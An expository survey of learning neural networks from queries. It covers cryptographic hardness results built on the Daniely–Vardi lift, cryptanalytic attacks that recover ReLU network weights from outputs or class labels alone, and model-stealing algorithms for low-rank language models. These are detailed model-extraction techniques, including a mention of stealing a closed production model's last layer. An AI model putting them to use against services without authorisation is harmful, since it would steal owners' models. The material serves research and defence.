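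Suppose the attacker moves all eight bits of one message byte towards 1/2 by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. An S-box output bit that was 1 drops to $1-8\varepsilon$, but one that was 0 stays at exactly 0. Any change is likely to spread through the later rounds and alter the ciphertext. If the ciphertext does not change, all eight output bits were probably 0, which happens for only one S-box input, 01010010. The attacker tries message bytes until one leaves the ciphertext unchanged, then takes the exclusive-or of that byte with 01010010 to get the key byte. Recovering all 16 key bytes takes at most $16\times256=4{,}096$ trials, compared with $2^{128}$ possible keys. Forcing every input into the range from 0 to 1 does not prevent the attack, because its inputs are already in that range.

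The definition of a pseudorandom function covers only queries at bit strings. A network can therefore compute such a function correctly on every bit string and still reveal the key when queried at real-valued inputs between 0 and 1.

### The lift from bits to Gaussian inputs

Theorists usually study networks with real inputs under the standard Gaussian distribution, which draws each of the $d$ coordinates of the input $z$ independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The learner may make value queries at any point of $\mathbb{R}^d$ and must output a function $h$ with small mean squared error, $\mathbb{E}_z[(h(z)-F(z))^2]$, where $F$ is the unknown network.

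Let $\mathrm{sign}(t)$ be 1 if $t>0$ and 0 otherwise. The sign of each coordinate of a Gaussian input $z$ is a fair coin toss, so the obvious way to turn a hard Boolean function $f$ into one on real inputs is $f(\mathrm{sign}(z))$. But the sign function jumps at 0, and a ReLU network is continuous, so it can only approximate the jump with a steep ramp. If the learner receives only random examples and the network may have very large weights, the ramp can be so steep that hardly any example lands on it. A learner with queries can choose inputs on the ramp, however narrow it is.

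Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, found a way to make the output uninformative on the ramp. They used it to show that networks with three hidden layers are hard to learn from random Gaussian examples if local pseudorandom generators are secure. Their construction, known as the Daniely–Vardi lift, has two ingredients. The soft sign is 0 below $-\delta$, 1 above $\delta$, and a straight line in between:

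$$\mathrm{soft}(t)=\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(t+\delta)-\mathrm{ReLU}(t-\delta)}{2\delta}.$$

The penalty is 1 when $|t|\le\delta$, falls to 0 as $|t|$ grows to $2\delta$, and stays there:

$$\mathrm{bad}(t)=\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(t+2\delta)-\mathrm{ReLU}(t+\delta)-\mathrm{ReLU}(t-\delta)+\mathrm{ReLU}(t-2\delta)}{\delta}.$$

For a whole input, $\mathrm{soft}(z)$ applies the soft sign to each coordinate, and $\mathrm{bad}(z)$ is the sum of the penalties of all the coordinates. The lifted network is

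$$F(z)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(f(\mathrm{soft}(z))-\mathrm{bad}(z)\big).$$

Its crucial property is that replacing the soft sign by the true sign changes nothing:

$$F(z)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(f(\mathrm{sign}(z))-\mathrm{bad}(z)\big).$$

If every coordinate is at least $\delta$ away from 0, the soft sign and the true sign agree, so the two formulas do too. If some coordinate is closer to 0, the penalty is at least 1, and since $f$ is at most 1, both formulas give 0.

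This last step requires the network for $f$ to stay at or below 1 even when its inputs are fractions. Networks that imitate threshold circuits with whole-number weights meet this condition. If $s$ is the weighted sum of a threshold gate's input bits and $b$ is its threshold, the network can compute the gate as $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-b+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-b)$. This is always between 0 and 1, and it is 0 or 1 when $s$ is a whole number.

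As an example, let $f$ be the exclusive-or of two bits, which the network computes as $|x_1-x_2|$, and let $\delta=0.1$. Keep the first coordinate clearly positive at $z_1=1.3$, so that its soft sign is 1 and its penalty is 0, and move the second coordinate through the ambiguous region:

| $z_2$ | Soft sign of $z_2$ | Output of the network for $f$ | Penalty | $F(z)$ | Same value from the true signs |
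|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ReLU(1 − 0) = 1 |
| −0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | ReLU(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 |
| −0.05 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | ReLU(0 − 1) = 0 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ReLU(0 − 0) = 0 |

At $z_2=-0.05$, the network for $f$ outputs 0.75, a number that depends on how the network computes $f$ between the bits. This kind of answer revealed the AES key, but here the penalty removes it before it reaches the learner. At $z_2=-0.15$, the learner sees a fraction, but it can calculate the penalty of 0.5 itself, so it learns only that $f(1,0)=1$.

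### Answering real queries with Boolean ones

Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, noticed that the lift also works against learners with queries. Suppose an efficient learner $A$ can learn every lifted network from value queries. A second learner $B$, which can make only membership queries to the Boolean function $f$, can run $A$ and answer each of its queries $z$ as follows:

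1. Compute $\mathrm{sign}(z)$ and query $f$ at that bit string.
2. Compute $\mathrm{bad}(z)$, which depends only on $z$ and the public number $\delta$.
3. Return $\mathrm{ReLU}(f(\mathrm{sign}(z))-\mathrm{bad}(z))$.

This is exactly $F(z)$. When $A$ queries $(1.3,-0.15)$ in the example, $B$ queries $f$ at 10, receives 1 and returns 0.5. $B$ makes one Boolean query for each real-valued query by $A$, so real inputs give $A$ no information that $B$ could not get from Boolean inputs.

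Once $A$ has produced its hypothesis $h$, $B$ can use it to predict $f$ at a random challenge $x$. For each bit of $x$, $B$ draws a Gaussian random number and sets its sign to positive if the bit is 1 and negative if it is 0. The resulting vector $z$ has the Gaussian distribution, and its signs encode $x$. $B$ then guesses 1 if $h(z)>1/2$ and 0 otherwise.

With $\delta=1/(100d)$, the chance that any of the $d$ coordinates falls within $2\delta$ of 0 is less than 2%. If none does, $F(z)=f(x)$, and a wrong guess means $h(z)$ is off by at least 1/2, a squared error of at least 1/4. If the mean squared error of $h$ is at most 1/16, this happens at most a quarter of the time, so $B$ is right with probability at least 73%. That is impossible if $f$ is a pseudorandom function, because such a predictor would distinguish $f$ from a random function.

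### The theorem and its assumptions

Chen and colleagues conclude that if either the decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) or the learning with errors (LWE) assumption is true, no efficient algorithm can learn all polynomial-size ReLU networks of a certain constant depth to within a squared error of 1/16 under Gaussian inputs, even if it can query the network's value at any point in $\mathbb{R}^d$. For comparison, always answering 1/2 gives an error of about 1/4. As far as they know, theirs was the first hardness result for learning from queries over continuous inputs.

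DDH is the assumption that $g^{ab}$ looks random to any efficient algorithm given only $g^a$ and $g^b$. LWE is the assumption that linear equations with small random errors look random. For suitable parameters, anyone who could break LWE on random instances could also solve certain lattice problems in the worst case, such as estimating the length of the shortest nonzero vector in a high-dimensional grid of points. *Pseudorandom Functions and Lattices* (Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen, 2011) used lattice problems to construct the first shallow pseudorandom functions with no known efficient quantum attack.

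The depth in the theorem depends on which pseudorandom function is used. Since one layer of ReLU units can simulate one layer of threshold gates, a threshold circuit of depth $L$ becomes a network with $L$ hidden layers. The lift adds a hidden layer at the start for the soft sign and another at the end for the outer ReLU. Under DDH, threshold circuits of depth 4 can compute pseudorandom functions, so networks with six hidden layers are hard to learn. Under LWE, Chen and colleagues state only that some constant depth is enough.

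The argument works for Gaussian inputs and for any other distribution whose coordinates are independent, symmetric and not too heavily concentrated around 0. The coordinates of real loan applications are far from independent, because income, age and loan size are correlated.

The hard networks also get larger as the number of inputs, $d$, grows. Earlier work by three of the same researchers gave an algorithm for ReLU networks without constant terms. Its running time is polynomial in $d$, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the network's size and the allowed error. That factor may be enormous, but because it doesn't depend on $d$, a small network with thousands of inputs can be learnable.

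The theorem applies to networks that contain the penalty. The network that Gerault and colleagues attacked computed AES correctly on every bit string, but nothing suppressed its outputs for inputs between bit strings, and they recovered its key almost immediately. They also showed how to repair the network with a construction much like the lift. The repaired network rounds its inputs with a steep ramp, clips its outputs to between 0 and 1, and subtracts a penalty that brings every output to 0 if any input is ambiguous. Shamir argues that real-valued queries then reveal nothing about the key that queries at bit strings do not. The repair works for any cryptographic function and adds a constant number of layers and a number of units proportional to the number of inputs and outputs. The bank may therefore succeed if its supplier took no precautions, but a supplier that wants to hide something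 can do so with little extra computation.

### Two hidden layers without queries

Chen and colleagues also prove two results for networks with only two hidden layers, but these concern learners that cannot choose their inputs.

One hardness result applies to learners that receive random Gaussian examples. It is based on learning with rounding (LWR), a problem in which the secret is a vector $w$ of $n$ numbers modulo $q$. The observer sees random vectors $x$, each with the value of $w\cdot x$ modulo $q$ rounded to one of $p$ levels. The result assumes that no quasi-polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish these rounded values from random ones when $p$ and $q$ are polynomial in $n$. Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn two-hidden-layer networks to arbitrarily small inverse-polynomial error.

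The other result is for statistical-query learners, which never see individual examples. Such a learner specifies a bounded function of the input and output and receives its average up to some tolerance. Chen and colleagues prove, without any unproved assumption, that the learner needs either more than polynomially many averages or a negligibly small tolerance. This rules out most methods with proven guarantees for learning networks, including noisy gradient descent. It does not rule out every efficient method, because their simplest hard networks hide a parity function, and a learner with actual examples can discard the ambiguous examples and find the parity by solving linear equations.

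A learner with value queries could recover the secret vector $w$ from either kind of network. To find one entry of $w$, it can set all the other coordinates of $x$ to 0 and try every value of the remaining one. The rounded answers identify the entry, so $nq$ queries are enough for the whole vector, a polynomial number because $q$ is polynomial. This also works on the lifted network, because in a known region of inputs its output is $f(x)$ times a known positive number. The learner can choose every query from that region, whereas random examples fall in it only occasionally.

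These networks have only two hidden layers because Chen and colleagues compressed the lift to add just one. They replaced the outer ReLU with a sum over all the values that an inner whole number, such as $w\cdot x$, can take. This works only if the function depends solely on such a number and the number has polynomially many possible values. Pseudorandom functions need not have this form, so the theorem about queries uses the original lift.

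The preprint *Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026) strengthens the basis for the hardness result for random examples by replacing LWR with a new rounding problem, whose hardness it derives from worst-case lattice problems. If those lattice problems are hard for quantum computers, even a quantum learner cannot learn two-hidden-layer networks to within a squared error of 1/100 from noiseless random examples on a finite grid. The proof is long and new. A computer has checked a formal version of one central theorem, but Qian did not verify that the formal proof follows the one in the paper. The construction is only a weak pseudorandom function, which looks random on random inputs but has no guarantee for inputs an attacker chooses, so it does not show that two-hidden-layer networks are hard to learn from value queries.

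### Between one hidden layer and six

With value queries, an efficient algorithm from 2021 can learn every network with one hidden layer. Chen and colleagues left open what happens between that and the six layers of their theorem:

| Hidden layers | Learning from value queries | Learning from random Gaussian examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Efficient | Efficient for some kinds of network |
| 2 to 5 | Left open in 2022 | Hard if LWR is hard |
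| 6 or more | Hard if DDH is true | Hard if LWR is hard |

(Practical attacks do recover particular networks with several hidden layers, but the table concerns algorithms that must work for all of them.)

The boundary depends on how shallow a pseudorandom function can be. If threshold circuits of depth 3 could compute one, the lift would make networks with five hidden layers hard to learn, so an efficient query learner for all such networks would prove that no pseudorandom function exists in depth 3. Since the 1990s, researchers in circuit complexity have been trying to settle whether one exists.

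A less established candidate for five layers comes from Boneh and colleagues, who in 2018 proposed pseudorandom functions that alternate linear maps modulo 2 and modulo 3. Chen and colleagues cite one version that needs only three layers of gates, some of which count their inputs modulo a fixed number. The output of such a gate depends only on how many of its inputs are 1, so one layer of ReLU units can compute it. If this function is secure, networks with five hidden layers are hard to learn from value queries. However, Chen, Ji and Li (2025) point out in *Learning with Alternating Moduli, Arora-Ge over Composite Moduli, and Weak PRFs* that the evidence for these designs had amounted to assuming that they were secure. They formulate a cleaner assumption, but for weak pseudorandom functions.

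Other recent work on simple pseudorandom functions does not lower the six layers either:

- The tree construction, which works with any pseudorandom generator, has more than logarithmic depth even after improvements. Beimel, Malkin and Mazor, in *Structural Lower Bounds on Black-Box Constructions of Pseudorandom Functions*, write that it is still essentially the best general construction.
- Ding, Jain and Komargodski (2026), in *Logarithmic-Depth Pseudorandom Functions from Well-Founded Code-Based Assumptions*, reach logarithmic depth, so their circuits still get deeper as the input grows.
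- Ball, Ducros and colleagues (2025) study constant-depth circuits with AND, OR and parity gates. Known attacks can distinguish any function in this class from a random one in quasi-polynomial time, but they observe that these attacks fail if the attacker can make too few queries.

There has also been progress on the algorithms. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time*, a 2026 paper, answers another question that Chen and colleagues had left open. <br>

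The paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm for learning networks with one hidden layer and all-positive output weights from random Gaussian examples alone. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) gives an efficient query algorithm for learning a single ReLU unit when some of the answers are wrong.

Even a much shallower pseudorandom function would not close the gap completely. The original lift always adds two layers, so to reach networks with two hidden layers it would have to start from a function with none. Such a function is a weighted sum of its input bits plus a constant, and a learner can recover it with $d+1$ queries. A proof that two-hidden-layer networks are hard to learn from value queries would therefore need a different lift. An efficient algorithm for learning them would have to work for every combination of two layers of ReLU units.

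## Networks and language models that queries do recover

The networks in the hardness theorem for value queries output zero wherever their output could otherwise reveal their internal workings. Ordinary ReLU networks do not do this. Each unit creates a boundary where the slope of the output changes suddenly, and an observer who finds these boundaries can calculate the weights.

### What a crease reveals

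Take a network with two inputs and one hidden unit:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+2x_2-3).$$

The network's output is 0 on one side of the line $x_1+2x_2=3$ and rises steadily on the other, so its graph has a crease along that line. An observer who doesn't know the network's parameters can start by querying points on the axis $x_2=0$. At $x_1=0$ and $x_1=0.1$ the output is 0, so the slope is 0. At $x_1=10$ and $x_1=10.1$ the outputs are 14 and 14.2, so the slope is 2. The straight lines through these two pairs of points meet at $x_1=3$. A query there returns 0, as it should if there is only one crease between the two pairs, so $(3,0)$ lies on the crease.

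The observer now takes a small step $\varepsilon$ from this point in some direction $\Delta$, and the same step backwards. If the unit has weights $w$ and output weight $u$, then

$$\frac{f(x+\varepsilon\Delta)+f(x-\varepsilon\Delta)-2f(x)}{\varepsilon}=u\,|w\cdot\Delta|.$$

In a larger network the other units cancel out of this expression, because none of them switches on or off so close to the point. In the example, the direction $(1,0)$ gives 2 and $(0,1)$ gives 4, so the second weight is twice the size of the first. The direction $(1,1)$ gives 6, whereas weights of opposite sign would give 2, so the weights have the same sign and are in the ratio 1 to 2. Because the crease passes through $(3,0)$, the constant is $-3$ times the first weight.

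No query can determine the scale of a unit's weights. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+4x_2-6)$ with output weight 1 computes the same function as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+2x_2-3)$ with output weight 2. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) lists other changes that leave every output the same, such as reordering the units in a layer or merging two identical ones. An observer can therefore recover, at best, a network that computes the same function.

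The crease also doesn't show on which side the unit is active. In the example the flat side is obviously the inactive one, but in a larger network other units usually add a slope to both sides. With a single hidden layer this hardly matters, because

$$2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)+2t.$$

A wrong guess about the sign changes the output only by a linear function, which the observer can measure afterwards and add back.

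Creases from deeper layers are harder to use. A second-layer unit's crease is flat within any region where the first layer behaves linearly, but it bends where it crosses a first-layer crease. An attacker therefore recovers the first layer and then uses its outputs as coordinates, in which the second layer's creases are flat again. Each point on such a crease gives only the weights from first-layer units active at that point, so the attacker has to combine several points to get all the weights.

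### Guarantees for one and two hidden layers

Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, proved that value queries are enough for every network of the form

$$F(x)=\sum_{i=1}^k s_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x-b_i),\qquad s_i=\pm1.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, their algorithm outputs a one-hidden-layer network with mean squared error at most $\varepsilon$ under Gaussian inputs. Its query count and running time are polynomial in the number of inputs $d$, the number of units $k$, bounds on the weights and constants, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$.

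They settle for an approximation because exact recovery is impossible in general. Their example has one input:

$$F(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a-h)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-2a-h).$$

This function is zero everywhere except between $a$ and $a+h$, where it rises to $h/2$ and falls back. An observer who searches for creases by halving an interval sees a slope of 0 at both ends and in the middle, so cannot tell which half to keep. Finding the bump takes about $1/h$ queries, or a million if $h$ is a millionth of the interval. The bump is a real-valued analogue of the hidden password. However, missing a bump of width 0.01 adds less than $10^{-7}$ to the mean squared error, so an approximate learner can ignore it.

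The algorithm divides a random line into short equal intervals, measures the network's gradient in each, and treats the differences between gradients as candidate units. Linear regression then finds a combination of candidates that approximates $F$. Several nearly identical units can have creases too close together for the algorithm to separate, but Chen, Klivans and Meka prove that a much smaller group of units can approximate them.

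Exact recovery needs an assumption that excludes such bumps. In *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, Daniely and Granot (2021) require the network to be in general position. Among other things, the creases must not be too close together along the axes, and no two linear pieces along an axis may belong to the same linear function. The number of queries is then proportional to the number of weights, plus a term for locating the creases. The observer does not need to know the number of units in advance.

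Almost every one-hidden-layer network is in general position. Daniely and Granot show that adding a random number between $-2^{-d}$ and $2^{-d}$ to each weight gives a sufficiently regular network with probability at least $1-2^{-d}$. With 100 inputs, this change would make the slopes on either side of the bump differ by about $10^{-30}$. Their theorem assumes exact answers, which would reveal a difference this small, but a service that returns 16 digits would not reveal it.

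Their second theorem covers networks with two hidden layers, which they call depth three. It makes two further assumptions:

- The first hidden layer has no more units than the network has inputs. The observer can then set the first layer's outputs to any non-negative values and so query the second layer directly.
- Any small change in a first-layer unit's output changes the final output. Every first-layer crease is then visible along its whole length.

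The second assumption holds for most networks whose second hidden layer has at least 3.5 times as many units as the first. Under these conditions, the algorithm recovers an equivalent network in polynomial time. This result does not settle whether value queries can learn every network with two hidden layers, because a network outside general position can violate all of these conditions.

Proofs for deeper networks need much stronger restrictions. In *Beyond Overparameterization*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recover every weight of deep networks whose units compute $t^k$ for an even $k\ge4$. No layer may be wider than the one before it, there are no constant terms, and all weights above the first layer must be non-negative. These restrictions make the output a convex function of the input, so it cannot contain a hidden bump. With $k=4$ and four hidden layers, the output is a polynomial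 of degree 256, and fitting it directly would take on the order of $d^{256}$ queries. The paper's method reduces the exponent to $L^2$ plus a term proportional to $L$ for a network with $L-1$ hidden layers, so the leading part here is 25. The number of queries is polynomial in $d$ for any fixed depth, but far too large to be practical.

### Attacks on trained networks

Cryptographers have taken a more practical approach, using methods that usually work on trained networks but are not guaranteed to work on every network. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov argued in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) that recovering a network resembles finding a cipher's key with chosen messages. Cipher designers had spent decades learning how to make ciphers resist such attacks, whereas networks are trained only to be accurate, so it would be surprising if networks happened to resist them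 too.

Their largest network, which recognised handwritten digits, had 784 inputs, 128 hidden units, one output and 100,480 parameters. They recovered it in under an hour with $2^{21.5}$ queries, about three million, or 30 per parameter. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about $2^{-25}$ on any input in the allowed range. Recovering a network with 80 inputs, two hidden layers of 40 and 20 units, one output and 4,020 parameters took about 370,000 queries. The attacker knew the architecture, could submit any real-valued input, and received the raw output in 64-bit arithmetic.

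<br>

In a network with several hidden layers, getting one of the missing signs wrong makes the calculated outputs of that layer wrong, along with everything the attacker infers about the next layer. Carlini and colleagues could find the signs one by one in networks whose layers shrink enough from one to the next. In general, they had to try every combination of signs, and a layer of 256 units has $2^{256}$ combinations.

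Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed this exponential search with a technique called neuron wiggling. The attacker starts on a unit's crease and makes a small change to the input that affects this unit much more than the others in its layer. If the attacker had full control over the inputs to a layer of 256 units, each of the others would typically move only about a sixteenth as much. The change passes through to the output if it makes the unit active, but is blocked if it leaves the unit at zero, so the output usually changes more on the active side. The attacker repeats the test at 200 points on the crease and takes a majority vote on which side is active.

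They tested this on an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.25 million parameters. They estimated that finding all 2,048 signs would take 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. Wiggling got ten signs wrong, all among those marked as uncertain. But the experiment recovered only signs and relied on the 2020 method for everything else. The classifier was also weak, with 52% accuracy on a standard image test where the best models exceeded 99%.

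Even a few wrong signs can make a complete attack fail. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Foerster and colleagues found such failures common, and that testing more points often did not help. Foerster and colleagues recommended trying both signs for the difficult units, which works only when there are few of them. Their complete attacks were on networks with at most 100 hidden units in two layers.

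### When the network returns only a class

If the bank's loan classifier answers only yes or no, the observer sees no slopes. Almost every crease is also invisible, because the answer is the same on both sides. The boundary between approved and rejected applications is still visible, and the bank can find a point on it by taking one application of each kind and repeatedly halving the distance between them.

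Suppose the classifier approves an application when the score

$$x_2-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-2)$$

is positive. To the left of $x_1=2$ the boundary is the horizontal line $x_2=0$, and to the right it is the rising line $x_2=x_1-2$. The bend at $(2,0)$ lies on the hidden unit's crease. With $d$ inputs, a crease has dimension $d-1$ and such a bend has dimension $d-2$, so two different bends from the same unit are enough to determine its crease.

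*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) gave the first method for recovering an equivalent network from class labels alone. The method took exponential time, and the experiments used networks with at most four hidden units. Soon afterwards, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues presented an attack that they described as polynomial in both queries and time (*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, 2024).

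Their attacker follows the boundary until it bends, groups the bends that could belong to the same unit, and calculates that unit's crease. To find the sign, the attacker walks along the boundary away from the crease in both directions. Units in later layers usually switch sooner on the active side, because there the unit passes changes on to them. The attacker therefore counts a vote for whichever side has the shorter walk to a bend from a later layer.

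They applied this to an image classifier with 832 hidden units in four layers and 935,370 parameters. It recovered the sign of every unit, and usually recovered weights to at least 18 bits of precision. However, this was not a complete attack from queries:

- When attacking each layer, they assumed that they had already recovered all the earlier ones perfectly.
- They left out the time needed to group the bends, which would have taken weeks with the simplest method.
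- They calculated some gradients directly from the network, where a real attacker would have to make queries.

Complete attacks have succeeded only on smaller networks. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) recovered trained networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 units each. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of Gaussian inputs, and the attack missed only units that were never or rarely active. Finding enough bends still took many queries. *Normal Alignment* (2026) improves the vote on signs by comparing the directions of the boundary on either side of a bend, and claims to recover all signs in polynomial time without trying combinations of signs.

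### Units that never switch off

Whether these attacks take polynomial time depends on how easily the attacker can find the boundary where each unit switches between on and off. The 2024 attack assumes that a polynomial number of queries is enough. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) tested this assumption on accurate trained networks and found units that stayed on, or stayed off, through a very large number of queries. The number of queries needed to switch some of these units grew exponentially with the network's depth.

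A unit that is always off does no harm to the attack, since it contributes nothing to the output. A unit that is always on does contribute. Let $p$ be such a unit, with weights $w_p$ and constant $b_p$. Let $y$ be the outputs of the layer before it, and $z_j$ the outputs of the other units in its own layer. A unit in the next layer then receives

$$\sum_{j\neq p}v_jz_j+v_p(w_p\cdot y+b_p)+c.$$

This unit's crease is not flat in terms of the $z_j$, because the middle term also depends on $y$. An attacker who has missed $p$ expects it to be flat. Ito and colleagues show that a single such unit can stop the attack, and that ignoring it causes a substantial error.

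Earlier researchers had noticed these units but thought they did not matter much. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found none that were always on in their trained network, and expected the next layer's weights to absorb any that did occur. This can fail because the values $z_j$ in the formula do not generally determine $y$. The next layer could then absorb the missing term only if it had a direct connection to $y$, which an ordinary layered network lacks.

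Ito and colleagues propose a fix called cross-layer extraction. The next layer's creases are easier to find and reveal the product $v_pw_p$, which carries information about the missing weights, so the attacker uses them to recover unit $p$ instead of waiting for it to switch off. The copy gives the same outputs as long as the units that seemed always on or always off stay that way. On random inputs, the chance that one of them switches is exponentially small.

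The claim that recovery takes only polynomial resources therefore seems defensible for a copy that is right on almost all inputs, but not for one that is right on every input. Random queries would miss a unit that switches only on extremely rare inputs, just as they miss a hidden password. This makes no difference for predicting behavior in ordinary applications, but a planted trigger could be an input on which the copy and the original disagree.

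### Unknown architectures and limited precision

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows how many layers the network has and how wide they are. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, recover these numbers along with the weights. Their attacker guesses the width of a layer, starting at 1, and continues the attack until it is clear whether the guess was right. If the layer has 20 units and the guess is 23, the weights recovered for the next layer end in exactly three zeros, one for each unit that does not exist. If the guess is 20 or less, there are no such zeros.

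A second test checks pairs of inputs that should give equal outputs if the guess is right, and another finds the last hidden layer. Complete attacks succeeded on a range of networks, including some with hidden layers wider than their input. The attacks needed the raw outputs, but a supplier of a small network cannot rely on keeping the architecture secret.

Low precision is a better defence, at least for now. The attacks compare outputs at points extremely close together, which requires many significant digits. 64-bit numbers have about 16, while 16-bit numbers have about three. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the existing polynomial-time attacks rely on high precision and small or simple networks, and do not apply to its own larger image models with 16-bit arithmetic. Chen, Dong and colleagues extended the attacks to units that pass on a fraction of each negative input, and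 to services that return only the highest few probabilities. They also found that methods based on second differences fail when hidden layers are much wider than the layers before them.

### Language models as tables of continuations

Methods based on creases do not transfer easily to language models, because their inputs are sequences of discrete tokens (words or parts of words), which an observer cannot change by tiny amounts. But a language model can have another kind of structure that queries expose, similar to the observation table in L*.

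Formally, a language model is a probability distribution over sequences of $T$ tokens. In a conditional query, the observer submits a prefix and receives a random continuation drawn from the model. For each prefix length, the model defines a table with a row for every prefix $h$, a column for every continuation $c$, and $\Pr[c\mid h]$ in each cell. L* can learn a deterministic automaton because the automaton's table has few distinct rows. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, need only the weaker condition that each table has low rank. A table has rank at most $S$ if every row is a weighted sum of the same $S$ rows.

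Suppose a model secretly picks one of two coins, each with probability 1/2, and tosses it for the whole sequence. One coin gives 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.2. Longer histories give ever more precise evidence about which coin it is, so the number of different rows keeps growing. But each row is a mixture of the predictions for the two coins, so the rank is 2. After two tosses, the rows for 11 and 00 are enough to reconstruct the row for 10:

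$$\text{row}(10)\approx0.368\,\text{row}(11)+0.632\,\text{row}(00).$$

The next toss is 1 with probability 0.867 after 11 and 0.211 after 00, so the formula correctly gives 0.452 after 10. This model is a simple hidden Markov model, a system that moves at random between hidden states and outputs a token at each step. Any hidden Markov model with $S$ states has rank at most $S$.

Liu and Moitra prove that an efficient algorithm can learn any distribution of rank $S$ from conditional queries. The algorithm's running time and number of queries are polynomial in $S$, $T$, $1/\eta$ and the number of possible tokens $A$. With probability at least $1-\eta$, it outputs a description of a distribution within $\eta$ of the original in total variation distance, so the two distributions' probabilities for any event differ by at most $\eta$. Anyone can then generate text from the copy without querying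 the original again.

The algorithm stores at most about $S$ representative prefixes of each length, along with their next-token probabilities. It also stores coefficients that express each representative, extended by one token, in terms of the representatives of the next length. To generate text, it only has to track the current coefficients. Small errors in these could grow exponentially with the length of the text, so after each token the algorithm solves an optimisation problem that moves its current estimate to a nearby valid one. Liu and Moitra measure closeness by relative entropy, with which this step does not increase the error. An earlier algorithm by Kakade and colleagues lacked such a correction and needed an extra condition on the model.

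### How queries get round noisy parity

Random samples would not be enough if, as researchers widely believe, learning a parity function from noisy examples is intractable. For example, a model could output 100 random bits and then the parity of a secret subset of them, flipped with probability 10%. A hidden Markov model can generate this output with few states, because the states only have to encode the position and a running parity. But learning that model from samples would require learning the parity function from noisy examples.

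Conditional queries make the secret subset easy to recover. The observer submits a prefix of 100 bits with a single 1, in position $i$, and looks at the final bit. Without noise, this bit would be 1 exactly when position $i$ is in the subset. The observer submits the same prefix 21 times and takes the majority answer, which is wrong about once in 700,000 attempts. Repeating this for all 100 positions takes 2,100 queries and almost certainly reveals the whole subset. An observer with only random samples would practically never see the same 100 bits twice, and so could not average out the noise.

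### Low logit rank

The probabilities of real language models do not have such a simple structure, but their logits come closer. Logits are the scores from which a model calculates its next-token probabilities, and they equal the logarithms of those probabilities up to an additive constant. A logit query submits a prefix and returns the log probability of every possible next token. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) note that many commercial services support these queries. They also report that earlier researchers used suitable queries to steal the last layer of a closed production model.

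A language model's logits can be arranged in a table with a row for each history $h$ and a column for each pair of a further piece of text $c$ and a token $z$. The entry is the logit of $z$ after $h$ followed by $c$, minus the average logit over all tokens. A model has logit rank $d$ if every such table has rank at most $d$. It is then equivalent to a machine that keeps a list of $d$ numbers, multiplies the list by a matrix chosen according to each new token and its position, and uses another matrix to compute the next logits. Even at rank 2, these models can contain noisy parities, so learning them from samples alone is presumably intractable.

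Golowich and colleagues prove that logit queries make language models with low-rank logit tables learnable, even if the low rank is only approximate. The table's entries must be close on average to those of a rank-$d$ table, for histories and continuations that the model would typically produce. The algorithm then runs in polynomial time and outputs a distribution that is easy to sample from. The distance between this distribution and the model's is bounded by a polynomial in the approximation error, the rank, the number of tokens and the length of the text.

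To test whether real models meet the condition, Golowich and colleagues built a table from 4,000 histories and 4,000 continuations of up to 20 tokens, using OLMo2-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters. The average error of the best rank-$d$ approximation fell roughly as $1/d^{0.1}$, a rate at which halving the error takes about 1,000 times the rank. The error was almost the same for smaller parts of the table, which suggests that it would not get much worse for a larger one. The theorem needs the error to fall as $1/d^C$ for some sufficiently large constant $C$, so its guarantee does not yet apply to OLMo2-1b as measured. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge this difference between the measured and required rates.

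They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories. The copy had rank 4,000 and produced recognisable but odd sentences, including one about a baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper". It did better than earlier models with learning guarantees could, but was still far from faithful to the original.

### Worst-case networks and typical ones

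These results don't contradict the hardness theorems, because the theorems cover different networks. The lifted networks of Chen, Gollakota and colleagues contain many units whose creases would reveal the key, but the penalty hides them. A crease-finding attack would fail on such a network because it would find only the creases of the penalty, which is public.

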